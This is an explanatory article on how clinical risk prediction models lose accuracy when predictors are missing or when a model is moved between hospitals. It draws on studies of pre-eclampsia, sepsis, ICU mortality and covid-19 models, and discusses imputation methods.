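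Part of the larger model's advantage also comes from how the outcome is defined. Complications in these studies include a very low platelet count, kidney failure and liver dysfunction, and fullPIERS has a blood test for each. A woman whose platelets are already falling on admission is more likely to reach the threshold that defines the complication, though doctors would still want to know that they are falling. By contrast, miniPIERS predicted transfusions somewhat poorly in the fullPIERS women. When Payne and colleagues stopped counting a transfusion as a complication, its AUROC in these women rose from 0.713 to 0.758.

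Montgomery-Csobán and colleagues compared two models on the same 1,103 women. Their new model, PIERS-ML, has 18 predictors and an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.68 for fullPIERS. They also changed the statistical method and trained the new model on women from the same hospitals as the test sample, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the extra predictors. Adding a test does not always improve a model. The study that added placental growth factor, a protein measured in the mother's blood, to fullPIERS found no improvement.

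A model can also predict risk inaccurately when all its measurements are available. *Validation of the fullPIERS model for predicting severe maternal outcomes in preeclampsia* tested the model on 1,581 women at five Brazilian referral centres, where 14.9% had a severe outcome. Among women with a predicted risk below 2.35%, about 5.2% had a severe outcome, more than twice the highest predicted risk in that group.

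### When does a dropped test matter?

A test can be a good predictor by itself and still add little to a model. What counts is how much it reveals that the other predictors do not. Suppose that a score from bedside signs has an AUROC of 0.75 and a blood test has an AUROC of 0.70 when used alone. If both follow a bell curve with the same spread in patients with and without the outcome, the AUROC of the best combination is

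AUROC = Φ(D / √2), where D² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

Here a is the difference between the two patient groups' average bedside scores, in standard deviations, and b is the same difference for the blood test. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a = 0.95, and an AUROC of 0.70 to b = 0.74. The symbol r is the correlation between the score and the test among patients with the same outcome, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x.

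| Correlation between bedside score and test | AUROC with both | Loss if the test is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.78 | 0.75 | None |

The same blood test improves accuracy by 0.05 in the first row and not at all in the last. In the Ugandan study, the information in weight, arm circumference and feeding overlaps with that in many of the discarded predictors, so discarding them reduced accuracy only slightly. Emergency patients with abnormal blood tests often also breathe fast, need oxygen or look ill enough for an urgent triage rating, which may be why the blood tests improved accuracy less than the triage observations did.

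Platelets and liver enzymes in pre-eclampsia are probably closer to the first row, since both can become abnormal before a woman feels unwell. This is a better reason to expect a real loss of accuracy in miniPIERS than the gap between the published AUROCs. A CT scan after a head injury should be similarly hard to replace, because it can show bleeding in a patient who is still awake and talking. A model without the scan would give that patient the same risk as an otherwise similar patient with a normal scan. If such patients are rare, the error would barely lower its AUROC, as with diabetes in the cardiovascular scores.

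### Replacing a measurement with a simpler one

Sometimes a hospital can measure something close to the missing predictor. The standard intensive care score for organ failure, SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), recently added one such replacement. The original version gives zero to four points for each of six organ systems. The lung score uses the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Measuring this pressure requires an arterial blood sample and a machine to analyse it. Even hospitals that have the machine use it selectively. In *Practice of oxygen administration in patients hospitalized in internal medicine wards*, a study at one hospital, only 17% of ward patients had the test.

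Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) updated the score in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, using data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. When there is no arterial blood test, SOFA-2 lets staff take oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger, and divide it by the same fraction of inspired oxygen. The new score has its own cut-offs for this ratio, listed in *PaO2/FiO2 and SpO2/FiO2 ratios revisited*. For example, a patient gets two points at 225 or below on the blood test ratio or 250 or below on the oximeter ratio.

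SOFA-2 had an AUROC of 0.79 for death, compared with 0.77 for the original SOFA. The two scores differ in several ways, so this comparison does not show how much accuracy a hospital loses by using an oximeter. In the same review, the lung component alone had an AUROC of 0.615 in the new version and 0.610 in the old. Because this component predicts death so weakly by itself, measuring it less precisely probably would not make the total score much less accurate.

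Some studies provide more direct evidence by comparing the two ratios in the same patients. The ward study cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between them. *Peripheral arterial oxygen saturation to fraction of inspired oxygen ratio* estimated the blood test ratio from the oximeter ratio in 703 critically ill patients. The estimate identified 90% of those whose true ratio was below 300, but it also put a third of the other patients below 300. The replacement therefore misses few patients with poor lung function, but it makes some patients' lungs look worse than they are.

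Part of the problem is that saturation cannot exceed 100%, while the pressure of oxygen in the blood can keep rising. *Limitations of SpO2 / FiO2-ratio for classification and monitoring* reports that the oximeter ratio performs well only when saturation is 97% or lower. A patient breathing 40% oxygen with an arterial oxygen pressure of 150 mmHg has a blood test ratio of 150 / 0.4 = 375, which earns no points. If the same patient's saturation is 100%, the oximeter ratio is 100 / 0.4 = 250, which would earn two. Staff can often avoid this error by turning the oxygen down until saturation falls to 97% or below, if the patient can safely tolerate it.

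Replacing a missing variable with another measurement from the same patient is very different from entering one fixed value for everyone. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress toward a more inclusive and equitable global sepsis* supports the clearer rules for missing data, but one rule lets staff assume in some cases that a missing consciousness score is normal. This is the same crude fix as entering a normal value for missing lactate, and consciousness ranked near the top of the predictors in emergency triage.

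Montgomery-Csobán and colleagues tested PIERS-ML on 2,901 women at two English hospitals that had not collected oxygen saturation, so they entered 97% for every woman. The model still separated the women well by risk. Its five risk groups, from lowest to highest, had complication rates of 0%, 1%, 4%, 33% and 67%.

The assumption did little visible harm, probably because low saturation is rare in these women. Only 9 of the 2,081 women in the miniPIERS cohort fell below 90% within 48 hours. But for those few women, the missing value could be the most important one. *Usability and Feasibility of PIERS on the Move* reports that complications are more than 30 times as likely when saturation is below 93%. The system it describes therefore pairs miniPIERS with a pulse oximeter that plugs into a phone, restoring a predictor that Payne and colleagues had left out.

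### Simple models that still need too much

Even a model without laboratory tests may need information that is hard to collect in the hospitals it is meant to help. *Prognostic models for predicting in-hospital paediatric mortality in resource-limited countries* (Ogero, Sarguta and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 models that predict deaths among children in hospital in low- and middle-income countries. The typical model had only seven predictors, but some models required laboratory work or other information that was hard to obtain. Sixteen had an AUROC of at least 0.80, but this is weak evidence that short lists of predictors work well, because Ogero and colleagues did not rate any of the 21 as having a low risk of bias. The developers of one model had considered ten predictors with data on only 60 deaths, and independent researchers had tested only five of the models on other patients.

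Pulse oximetry is a common requirement. Every small model from the Ugandan discharge study includes oxygen saturation, so a hospital without an oximeter cannot use any of them. Smart Triage, a model for sick children that was recalibrated in Kenya, also needs oxygen saturation, along with temperature, heart rate, arm circumference and five facts that staff can observe or ask about. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* reports AUROCs of 0.826 and 0.784 at two Kenyan hospitals, and a calibration slope of 0.72 at the first. A busy clinic might not match those results, because the study supplied its own nurses and oximeters and excluded children who needed treatment within 15 minutes. There is no version without oximetry, so we cannot tell how much accuracy the oximeter adds.

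A model that needs no laboratory tests may still not suit a hospital's patients. At a referral hospital in Zanzibar, only 594 of 2,218 women with high blood pressure in pregnancy met the inclusion criteria for *Retrospective validation study of miniPIERS prediction model in Zanzibar* (2020).

In *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model*, Fuller, Hasan and colleagues (2023) developed a covid-19 model for middle-income countries. They trained it on 282,051 emergency patients in South Africa's Western Cape, 4.0% of whom died or needed critical care within 30 days. The model uses age, sex, symptoms, existing illnesses, vital signs, consciousness and oxygen support, but no blood tests or scans. They warn that the need for pulse oximetry may still limit its use in poorer countries. Oxygen saturation, which pulse oximetry measures, was one of the model's four most important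 predictors.

The model had an AUROC of 0.91 in the Western Cape. This may be too high, because the oxygen support variable had a category for intubated patients, and intubation in the emergency department counted as an adverse outcome. At two hospitals in Sudan, where the records had no temperature, immune status or level of consciousness, the AUROC was only 0.62. The missing predictors may not explain the whole drop, because the Sudanese patients were also much sicker, with an adverse outcome in 35.7%, and only half had complete data for the remaining predictors. The AUROC also fell in Britain, to 0.72, even though the records there included every predictor.

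## When a model does worse at a new hospital, how much is due to missing variables?

The three predictors missing from the Sudanese records may explain only part of why Fuller and colleagues' covid-19 model did much worse in Sudan than in South Africa. The model's AUROC also fell in Britain, where no predictor was missing, by about two-thirds as much as in Sudan.

A model can do worse at a new hospital for three broad reasons. The hospital may not collect all of the model's predictors. Its patients may be harder to separate by risk or have a different average risk. Its staff may also measure, test and treat differently, so that the same entry in the record means something different. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* lists the inability to measure some predictors as one of the usual explanations, alongside measurement error, missing data and differences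 in coding.

Lasko and Strobl add that some models that seem to fail because they were moved to a new hospital are only overfitted, and would also have done worse on new patients at the original hospital. They separate causes that developers can control, such as overfitting, from causes inherent in how hospitals produce data. They know of no experiment that measures how much each group of causes contributes to the drop in performance, so any estimate has to come from studies with other aims.

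### One covid-19 model in Britain and Vietnam

The most informative of these studies is by Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*. Their British model uses 25 vital signs and blood results to identify covid-19 in patients arriving at hospital. They wanted to use it at two infectious disease hospitals, one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Hanoi. The hospitals' shared database has only 14 of the 25 variables: five vital signs and nine blood results, including haemoglobin, platelets, creatinine and the total white cell count. It lacks albumin, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and separate counts for each type of white cell. Two of those counts, eosinophils and basophils, had strongly influenced the predictions in earlier British work.

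Yang and colleagues trained their models on emergency patients in Oxford. The cases were 701 people with confirmed covid-19 from the first wave. The controls came from almost 115,000 visits before the pandemic, so none could have had the disease. They then tested the models on later Oxford patients, on patients at three other English hospital groups, and on 3,431 patients in Vietnam. In England, they tested both the full set of predictors and the reduced set of 14. The ranges below cover three types of model (logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network). The Vietnamese figures are for the neural network, which did best there.

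| Patients tested | AUROC with 25 predictors | AUROC with 14 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 0.854–0.877 | 0.784–0.803 |
| Portsmouth | 0.832–0.877 | 0.812–0.817 |
| Birmingham | 0.846–0.860 | 0.757–0.776 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.875–0.905 | 0.773–0.804 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Unknown | 0.577 |
| Hanoi | Unknown | 0.515 |

Restricting the model to the predictors available in Vietnam cut its AUROC at Oxford from about 0.87 to about 0.79. Yang and colleagues mostly describe this loss by comparing the reduced models with results from earlier British papers. Their own tests with all 25 predictors give nearly the same figures as those papers, so a change in methods does not explain the loss. Without those tests, the comparison would be weak evidence, because methods can change between papers.

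Within England, missing predictors explain nearly all of the loss in performance. The full and reduced models each performed about as well at the three other hospital groups as at Oxford, but dropping 11 predictors lowered performance by up to about 0.10.

In Vietnam, by contrast, the reduced network did much worse. It scored about 0.79 at Oxford, already without the 11 predictors, but 0.21 lower in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.28 lower in Hanoi, where it did little better than guessing. Yang and colleagues had chosen a threshold meant to detect 85% of cases. In Ho Chi Minh City, the network flagged 91% of patients with covid-19 but also 86% of those without it, so it was useless for deciding whom to isolate or treat first.

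### Different patients, different comparison

Both Vietnamese hospitals specialise in infectious diseases and took in severe covid-19 cases from elsewhere. The patients in the study were all in intensive care, although their measurements dated from admission to hospital. In Ho Chi Minh City, 75% of them had covid-19, and in Hanoi 65% did, compared with 4% to 12% in the English groups.

The AUROC depends on who the patients without the disease are, and a high prevalence does not in itself lower it. In England, these patients included people with any reason for an emergency visit, such as a broken leg, whereas in Vietnam most had another serious infection. Bacterial pneumonia affects vital signs and blood results much as covid-19 does.

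An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a model's score is on average 1.2 standard deviations higher in covid-19 patients than in ordinary emergency patients, but only 0.3 higher than in patients with other severe infections. With bell-shaped scores, the AUROC is 0.80 for the first comparison and 0.58 for the second. If one in twenty of the patients without covid-19 at a general hospital has another severe infection, the AUROC there is

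0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.58 = 0.79

At a hospital where all of them do, it is 0.58. These figures are close to the real ones for Oxford and Ho Chi Minh City, but both hospitals in the example use the same formula, predictors and equipment.

The example shows that case mix could produce a drop of this size, but the hospitals also differed in other ways. The Oxford test data end in March 2021 and the Vietnamese data run to December 2022, and vaccines and new variants changed the typical covid-19 patient over that time. Some values also look wrong. The lowest haemoglobin in the Vietnamese data is 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life, while 11 grams per decilitre would be unremarkable. Yang and colleagues suspect an error in units or data entry, but left such values in to keep the test realistic. Uncertain diagnoses are less likely to explain the drop. Some patients in Hanoi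 had only a rapid test or a written diagnosis, but the AUROC was no better among those with a laboratory-confirmed result, at 0.492.

### What synthetic values and local retraining reveal

Yang and colleagues estimated the 11 missing predictors for each Vietnamese patient. They found the British patients who were most similar on the 14 recorded predictors, then combined those patients' values for the other 11. With these synthetic values, the network's AUROC rose only from 0.577 to 0.590 in Ho Chi Minh City and from 0.515 to 0.522 in Hanoi.

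The missing tests may still matter in Vietnam. The synthetic values depend entirely on the 14 recorded predictors and on how British patients' results are related to one another, so they add no new facts about a Vietnamese patient, such as whether that person's eosinophil count is low. A real blood count might have helped a great deal or not at all.

Retraining on local data helped much more. Yang and colleagues adjusted the Oxford network's weights using the earliest fifth of the patients in Ho Chi Minh City, about 360 people. They used another fifth to set the threshold and tested the network on the rest. On those remaining patients, retraining raised the AUROC from 0.562 to 0.707. In Hanoi, whose patients had played no part in the retraining, the AUROC rose from 0.515 to 0.653.

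Networks trained only on local patients also beat the original. One trained in Ho Chi Minh City scored 0.664 there, and one trained in Hanoi scored 0.662 there. All these networks used the same 14 predictors, so the predictors held useful information that the Oxford weights did not capture. One likely reason is that the best weights for telling covid-19 from broken legs differ from the best weights for telling it from pneumonia.

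Part of this 0.145 gain could still be an indirect effect of leaving out the 11 predictors. If their values are distributed differently in Vietnam, the best weights for the other 14 will differ too, as in any reduced model. Retraining corrects for this difference as well as for any change in the disease or the comparison group.

### How much do results vary when hospitals share the same predictors?

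Another approach is to test a model across hospitals that all record its variables, so that any loss in performance must have a cause other than missing variables. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, did this using eICU, a database of intensive care stays at American hospitals that share a remote monitoring programme. They predicted death in hospital from 14 predictors: age, whether the stay followed planned surgery, and 12 physiological measurements. They fitted a logistic regression at each of the ten hospitals with the most stays and tested it at the others, always using 1,631 stays to keep sample size from affecting the comparison. They then repeated this with the hospitals grouped into four regions, using 5,000 stays from each.

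| Model moved between | AUROC, middle half of results | Calibration slope, middle half of results | Typical change in AUROC from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals | 0.777–0.832 | 0.725–0.983 | −0.018 |
| Four regions | 0.795–0.813 | 0.904–1.018 | −0.001 |

The typical loss between hospitals is small, but results vary widely. In a quarter of hospital pairs, the AUROC fell by more than 0.065. In another quarter it rose by more than 0.032, which can happen when the new hospital's patients are easier to rank. Models from the largest hospital, where mortality was unusually low, typically lost 0.087 when moved, about as much as the English hospitals lost by dropping 11 predictors.

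Calibration worsened more consistently, with most slopes below 1. Some of this is probably overfitting, because a model fitted to 1,631 stays with few deaths tends to give extreme predictions even for new patients at its own hospital. The regional models did better partly because they drew on a greater variety of hospitals and partly because they had three times as much data, but the study cannot separate the two effects.

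Even when hospitals share a list of predictors, some patients may not have a value for each one. Singh and colleagues filled gaps with the average across the whole database, so a hospital that seldom measured a predictor would have contributed many identical values. Their results may therefore include some loss of performance from missing data, even though the model included all 14 predictors.

They also found significant differences between the data of every pair of hospitals, but the size of the difference was only weakly related to the loss in performance. A hospital therefore cannot tell how much worse the model will do just by comparing its patients' ages and blood results with those in the development setting.

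Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used the same database but a longer list of 82 inputs. They trained one model on half of 46 hospitals and tested it on each of the others. Its AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation on the training hospitals, but ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 at the new ones. Deaths ranged from 56% to 143% of the number predicted. Some of this spread is due to chance, because the smallest hospitals contributed only about 500 stays each. Still, AUROCs differed by almost 0.25 between hospitals even though the formula and the list of inputs were the same.

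In *Regional performance variation in external validation of four prediction models*, Wickstrøm, Vitelli and colleagues (2021) tested four published covid-19 models in Oslo and London. The comparison is useful because some of the models had gaps in their data and others did not. The London records lacked lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood, for 88% of patients. The researchers filled in missing values with estimates from similar patients.

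| Model and outcome | Predictors often missing in London | AUROC in Oslo | AUROC in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, death | LDH (88%), oxygen saturation (33%) | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Allenbach, death or intensive care | Severity scale (34%) | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Zhang, death or other poor outcome | None above 5% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Zhang, death | None above 5% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The performance of the two Zhang models, whose predictors were almost complete, fell by 0.08 and 0.10, at least as much as the 0.08 drop for the Xie model, which was missing LDH. The drop for the Zhang model of death could be due to chance, since only 32 patients died in Oslo. Something other than missing variables, either in the London patients or in their care, made all four models do worse. The London patients were older, with a median age of 69 compared with 60 in Oslo, and about a quarter of them died, compared with a tenth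 in Oslo. They had also all arrived by 1 May 2020, whereas the Oslo patients arrived throughout the rest of that year too.

This shows that performance can drop this much even when no predictor is missing. The missing LDH may still have harmed the Xie model, which might have lost less performance than the others if LDH had been available.

### Same predictor, different measurement

Hospitals with identical patients and identical lists of predictors can still get different results from a model if they measure a predictor differently. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on performance of prediction models* (Luijken, Groenwold and van Calster, 2018) treats this as a problem of measurement error.

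Suppose a blood test averages one unit higher in patients with the outcome than in patients without it, and results within each group follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. A logistic model based on this test alone has an AUROC of 0.76 and a coefficient of 1, which is the difference in means divided by the variance. A second hospital has identical patients but a less precise analyser, which adds random error with a variance of 0.5. This raises the variance within each group to 1.5, so the AUROC falls to 0.72 and the correct coefficient becomes 1/1.5, or 0.67.

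If the second hospital uses the first hospital's model, the calibration slope will be 0.67, because the coefficient of 1 is too large for such noisy results. The predictions will be too extreme even though no values are missing and the patients are the same. If a model developed with the imprecise analyser is used with the precise one, its AUROC rises to 0.76, but its slope is 1.5, so its predictions are too cautious. A slope below 1 at a new hospital can therefore reflect overfitting, different patients or poorer measurement, and the slope alone is not enough to tell which.

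### When the decision to test becomes a predictor

Measurement practice also includes when staff measure something and in which patients. Hospitals usually collect blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round. As *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains, a sample taken at another time often means that someone was worried about the patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 types of laboratory test. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) reports that, for many common ones, the time of the order predicted death within three years better than the result did.

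A developer can add inputs for whether, when and how often staff ordered a test. These inputs take no extra work to collect, and they often improve a model at the hospital that built it. But they reflect the habits of that hospital's staff as well as the condition of its patients.

Measurement habits differed widely in records from two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Memphis. Among intensive care patients who did not go on to receive vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), staff measured lactate within the first day for 63% in Boston and 10% in Memphis. Researchers built models at each hospital to predict who would soon need these drugs. Some models used the latest vital signs and blood results, some used only which measurements staff had recently taken, and some used both.

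In Boston, the model that used only which measurements staff had taken ranked patients about as well as the model that used the actual results, for predictions up to six hours ahead. The same model often did no better than guessing in Memphis. There, the Boston model that used both kinds of input did better than the one that used results alone in only 2 of 24 comparisons. But when the researchers moved models between intensive care and the general wards within Memphis, the version with both did better in 21 of 24, probably because staff at one hospital share many habits.

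The researchers also tried including the testing inputs during training and then ignoring them when making predictions elsewhere. The Boston model usually did better in Memphis this way than when it was trained without them. Including the testing inputs seems to have kept some of Boston's habits from distorting the coefficients for the results themselves. For example, the Boston model trained without them had an implausible relationship between average blood pressure and the need for these drugs. The benefit was less clear for models built in Memphis.

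Groenwold uses a simulation to show why the loss can be so severe. About a third of 20,000 simulated patients have the outcome. Their risk depends on a predictor that doctors can measure and on a hidden factor that never appears in the record. Doctors measure the predictor in about half of the patients, mostly those in whom the predictor, the hidden factor or both are high. The model uses the measured value, along with an indicator for patients who have none. Groenwold then applies the model to new patients whose doctors have various testing habits:

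| Who has the test at the new site | c-statistic | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | Under 1 percentage point |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 10 points too high |
| A random half | 0.541 | 2 points too low |
| Nobody | 0.500 | 15 points too low |

In the top row, the model does better than it would if every patient had a value, because the decision to test also reveals something about the hidden factor. When testing is random, the model still gives each untested patient a risk of about 20%, even though these patients are now no healthier than anyone else. (The errors in that row look small only because overestimates for tested patients nearly cancel underestimates for the rest.)

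The bottom row describes a hospital that does not measure one of the model's predictors. Some machine learning models accept blanks, so they will run there without any warning. But if a blank in the development setting usually meant that the doctor saw no reason to test, the model will give every patient at the new hospital a low predicted risk. The harm then comes mainly from how the model learned to treat blanks.

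Groenwold points out that using a model can also make it less accurate at the hospital that built it. Once doctors know that cholesterol is in the formula, they may measure it in more patients, and a missing value then stops being a sign of low risk. This is more likely with a printed score chart, where doctors can see the predictors, than with software that calculates risks in the background.

### Latest values, trends and timing in 204 hospitals

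*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) is the largest test of these ideas. Pike trained models to predict death in hospital among patients who had spent 48 hours in intensive care, using data from 7,762 patients at one American hospital. Pike then tested the models on later patients at the same hospital and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. The simplest model used mainly the latest value of each measurement. A larger one added trends, variability and summaries of severity over the 48 hours. The largest also used the timing and frequency of measurements.

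| Information used | AUROC, same hospital later | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Trends and variability added | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Timing and frequency added | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends improved predictions at least as much at the other hospitals as at the home hospital. Timing and frequency helped at the home hospital but gave no clear gain at the others. When Pike gave each hospital, rather than each patient, equal weight, adding timing and frequency made the predictions slightly worse.

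The table also allows a rough comparison of two losses. A hospital that kept only the latest value of each measurement would lose about 0.03 by not having trends. The loss from moving to the other hospitals was between 0.05 and 0.06 for every model Pike used. The second figure is less certain, because the patients in the two columns differ and may not be equally easy to rank. The models for the other hospitals also left out ventilation, since Pike could not find a definition that matched in both databases.

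When Pike trained models on patients from many of the other hospitals, timing improved predictions both at hospitals left out of the training and at the original single hospital. This held even when Pike cut the training sample to 7,762 patients. A model trained on many testing habits may learn the part of the signal they share. Pike cautions that the databases also differ in other ways, so the variety of hospitals may not fully explain the result.

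Pike also simulated less frequent measurement in the same patients by randomly deleting measurements from the multi-hospital group's records. The model that included timing was better than the one with trends alone when records were complete, but worse when only a quarter of the measurements remained. Retraining it on records with the same proportion of measurements deleted restored its advantage, although the retrained model did worse on complete records. The deterioration therefore came from the mismatch between the training records and those used for prediction, as well as from the loss of information. Random deletion is a simplification, because staff who take fewer measurements choose which patients to leave out.

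### What would isolate the cost of missing predictors?

Yang and colleagues report three of the four scores needed to work out how much the missing predictors reduced performance in Ho Chi Minh City. At Oxford, the full model scored about 0.87 and the reduced model about 0.79. In Ho Chi Minh City, the reduced network scored 0.577. The fourth, the full model's score in Ho Chi Minh City, is unknown because the database there lacks the other 11 predictors.

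Simple subtraction suggests that dropping predictors cost 0.08 and moving the model cost 0.21, so that missing predictors account for about a quarter of the total. But the 0.08 is their cost in Oxford, and they could be worth more or less among patients with severe infections. The answer depends on the unknown score:

| Full model's AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City, if it were | Loss from moving the full model | Loss from lacking the 11 predictors there |
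|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Missing variables could plausibly account for a large or a small share of the drop in performance. Neutrophil counts and C-reactive protein tend to rise in bacterial infections, so they might help with the distinction that the reduced network failed to make. But the extra predictors may also contain more hospital-specific patterns, and a model that relies on those patterns would do poorly at other hospitals. When Yang and colleagues plotted covid-19 patients so that similar ones lay close together, the Oxford patients formed a separate cluster with all 25 predictors but not with the 14.

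To fill in the missing number, researchers would have to measure the 11 predictors in a sample of patients at the Vietnamese hospitals, even if the hospitals don't routinely collect them, and test the full and reduced models on those patients. The difference between the two models would be the loss in performance due to the missing predictors, and the full model's drop from its performance at Oxford would be the loss due to everything else. The sample would need to be fairly large. Even with about 1,100 patients, the uncertainty interval for the retrained network's AUROC of 0.707 was 0.654 to 0.756. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but a sample of one or two hundred could easily miss a loss of 0.07.

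Researchers should also refit both models to local patients and compare them again. If the gap between the models is large before refitting but small afterward, the missing predictors mattered mainly because the original weights were unsuitable without them, which local data can correct. If the gap remains large, the hospital needs to collect the missing predictors.

Analysts need further steps to separate the effects of different patients from those of different practices. Staff can measure the same patients with both hospitals' devices to isolate differences in equipment. To isolate differences in testing frequency, analysts can remove some measurements from complete records, as Pike did, preferably imitating how clinicians choose whom to test. Case mix is the hardest to isolate, because hospitals with different patients usually treat them differently too. Analysts can compare the model's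 performance in similar groups, for example by testing it at Oxford only on patients with severe infections. If its AUROC in that group also fell to about 0.58, the choice of comparison group would be enough to explain the result in Ho Chi Minh City.

A hospital that cannot collect the extra measurements even briefly can use an estimate from similar hospitals that already record them. Analysts there delete the predictors, refit the model and measure how much worse it does, as Yang and colleagues did at the English hospitals. The estimate would probably work well for another English general hospital, since the loss at the four English hospital groups was between roughly 0.04 and 0.10, taking the middle of each range. It would be much less informative for a specialist hospital in Hanoi.

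## Can the missing values be estimated?

A hospital that does not measure lactate can also keep the full model and estimate each patient's lactate from the variables it does record. The methods differ in how much data and computing they need while a patient is waiting.

### Filling a gap for one patient

The simplest method, entering the average lactate for everyone, needs only one stored number.

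Regression imputation instead stores an equation that estimates lactate from the other predictors. Analysts fit the equation in advance, using patients who have a lactate result. In the invented model for severe infection, the equation is 0.6 + 0.04 × age, so the software enters 1.8 for a 30-year-old and 3.8 for an 80-year-old, then runs the full model. If several predictors may be missing, the hospital needs a set of equations. *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* describes such a set for surgical patients in Utrecht. At the start of an operation, the software there always has the patient's age and sex, the type of anaesthetic and whether the patient is an outpatient, but other predictors may be missing.

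Multiple imputation accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate. The software draws several plausible lactates for the patient, calculates a risk from each and averages the risks. In the earlier example, three in four 60-year-olds have a lactate of 1 (a risk of 5.2%) and the rest have a lactate of 9 (37.8%). With many draws the average approaches 13.3%, which is the share who die, whereas entering the average lactate gives 9.1%. With only five draws, the risk is 11.7% if one of them is a 9 and 18.2% if two are, so a doctor who ran the calculation twice could get different answers for the same patient.

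Multiple imputation is also awkward to run at the bedside. Mercaldo and Blume point out that some versions must be completely rerun with the new patient added to the original data, and few hospitals have that data. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2024) conclude that deterministic imputation, which always gives the same value for the same patient, suits risk prediction better. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, cites research in which single imputation performed well but multiple imputation was more stable.

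Multiple imputation also uses the outcome during development but not when the model is in use. Developers who impute lactate in their own data need to include death among the variables that predict it, because patients who died tend to have had higher lactate than survivors of the same age. If they leave death out, the imputed lactates are related to it only through age. With half of the values missing at random, the estimated coefficient would then shrink from 0.3 to roughly 0.15. At the bedside, nobody knows the outcome yet, so the software has to impute lactate without it.

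For regression imputation, by contrast, developers should leave the outcome out from the beginning. A single lactate value calculated partly from the outcome would contain information about the outcome, so the model would give lactate too much weight.

### What an estimate cannot add

Entering the regression estimate of lactate in the full model gives −4.82 + 0.042 × age, the same reduced score that Sun and colleagues' method produced from the same numbers. The software uses only age, although it appears to use two predictors. Two 60-year-olds get the same estimated lactate and the same risk, even if one has a real lactate of 1 and the other 9.

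The same limit applies to every method. An estimate of Z calculated from X is a function of X, so a prediction based on X and that estimate is also a function of X. It can be no more accurate than the prediction of the best reduced model. Random draws only add noise. This is why synthetic values for 11 predictors barely raised the AUROC in Vietnam, and why imputing lactate did not reduce Delord's error in untested intensive care patients.

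Imputation is still useful for two reasons. First, a hospital can use one formula for every patient instead of maintaining several models, and can replace the estimate with a real result as soon as it arrives. Second, the hospital can combine information from different places. It can take the relation between Z and the outcome from the development setting, and the relation between Z and X from a setting more like its own. In the two-hospital example, imputing Z with the new site's own frequencies and averaging the two risks would correct the prediction from 16% to 25%.

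### When other records help

The limit applies to estimates calculated from the model's own predictors. Most hospitals also record many facts that the model does not use, and some of these may be closely related to the missing predictor. Developers often leave out one of two closely correlated variables because it adds little to the other. A hospital that lacks the variable they kept can use the omitted one to estimate it.

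Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice*, measured this benefit in 12,616 patients at a cardiovascular clinic in Utrecht. For each patient, they fitted a model with the eight Framingham predictors to all the other patients, deleted some of that patient's values, filled them in and calculated the risk. In one test they deleted total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and blood pressure treatment, which left age, sex and systolic blood pressure. Their imputation method needs only the average of each variable and the correlations between the variables. They also tried imputing with the help of ten variables from outside the model, including LDL cholesterol, haemoglobin A1c and previous cardiovascular disease.

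To see whether an imputation model built on one population works in another, the researchers repeated the test with averages and correlations from a different group of 3,880 patients at the same hospital.

| How the five values were filled in | Source of the averages and correlations | c-statistic | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | – | 0.705 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
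| Average | Same group | 0.680 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Estimated from the remaining predictors | Same group | 0.680 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Estimated with variables outside the model too | Same group | 0.696 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| Average | Other group | 0.680 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Estimated from the remaining predictors | Other group | 0.680 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Estimated with variables outside the model too | Other group | 0.684 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

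Estimating the five missing values from the remaining predictors was hardly better than entering averages. Using the extra variables recovered almost two-thirds of the loss in c-statistic and corrected the calibration slope.

For comparison in the same patients, Nijman and colleagues also fitted a reduced model with only age and sex. Its c-statistic was 0.679, so the eight-predictor model with five estimated values ranked patients no better. Imputation was clearly better only when it used the extra variables. A reduced model that used those variables directly as predictors might have done as well or better, but the study did not include one. A hospital would need local outcomes to refit such a model, but not to estimate the correlations for imputation.

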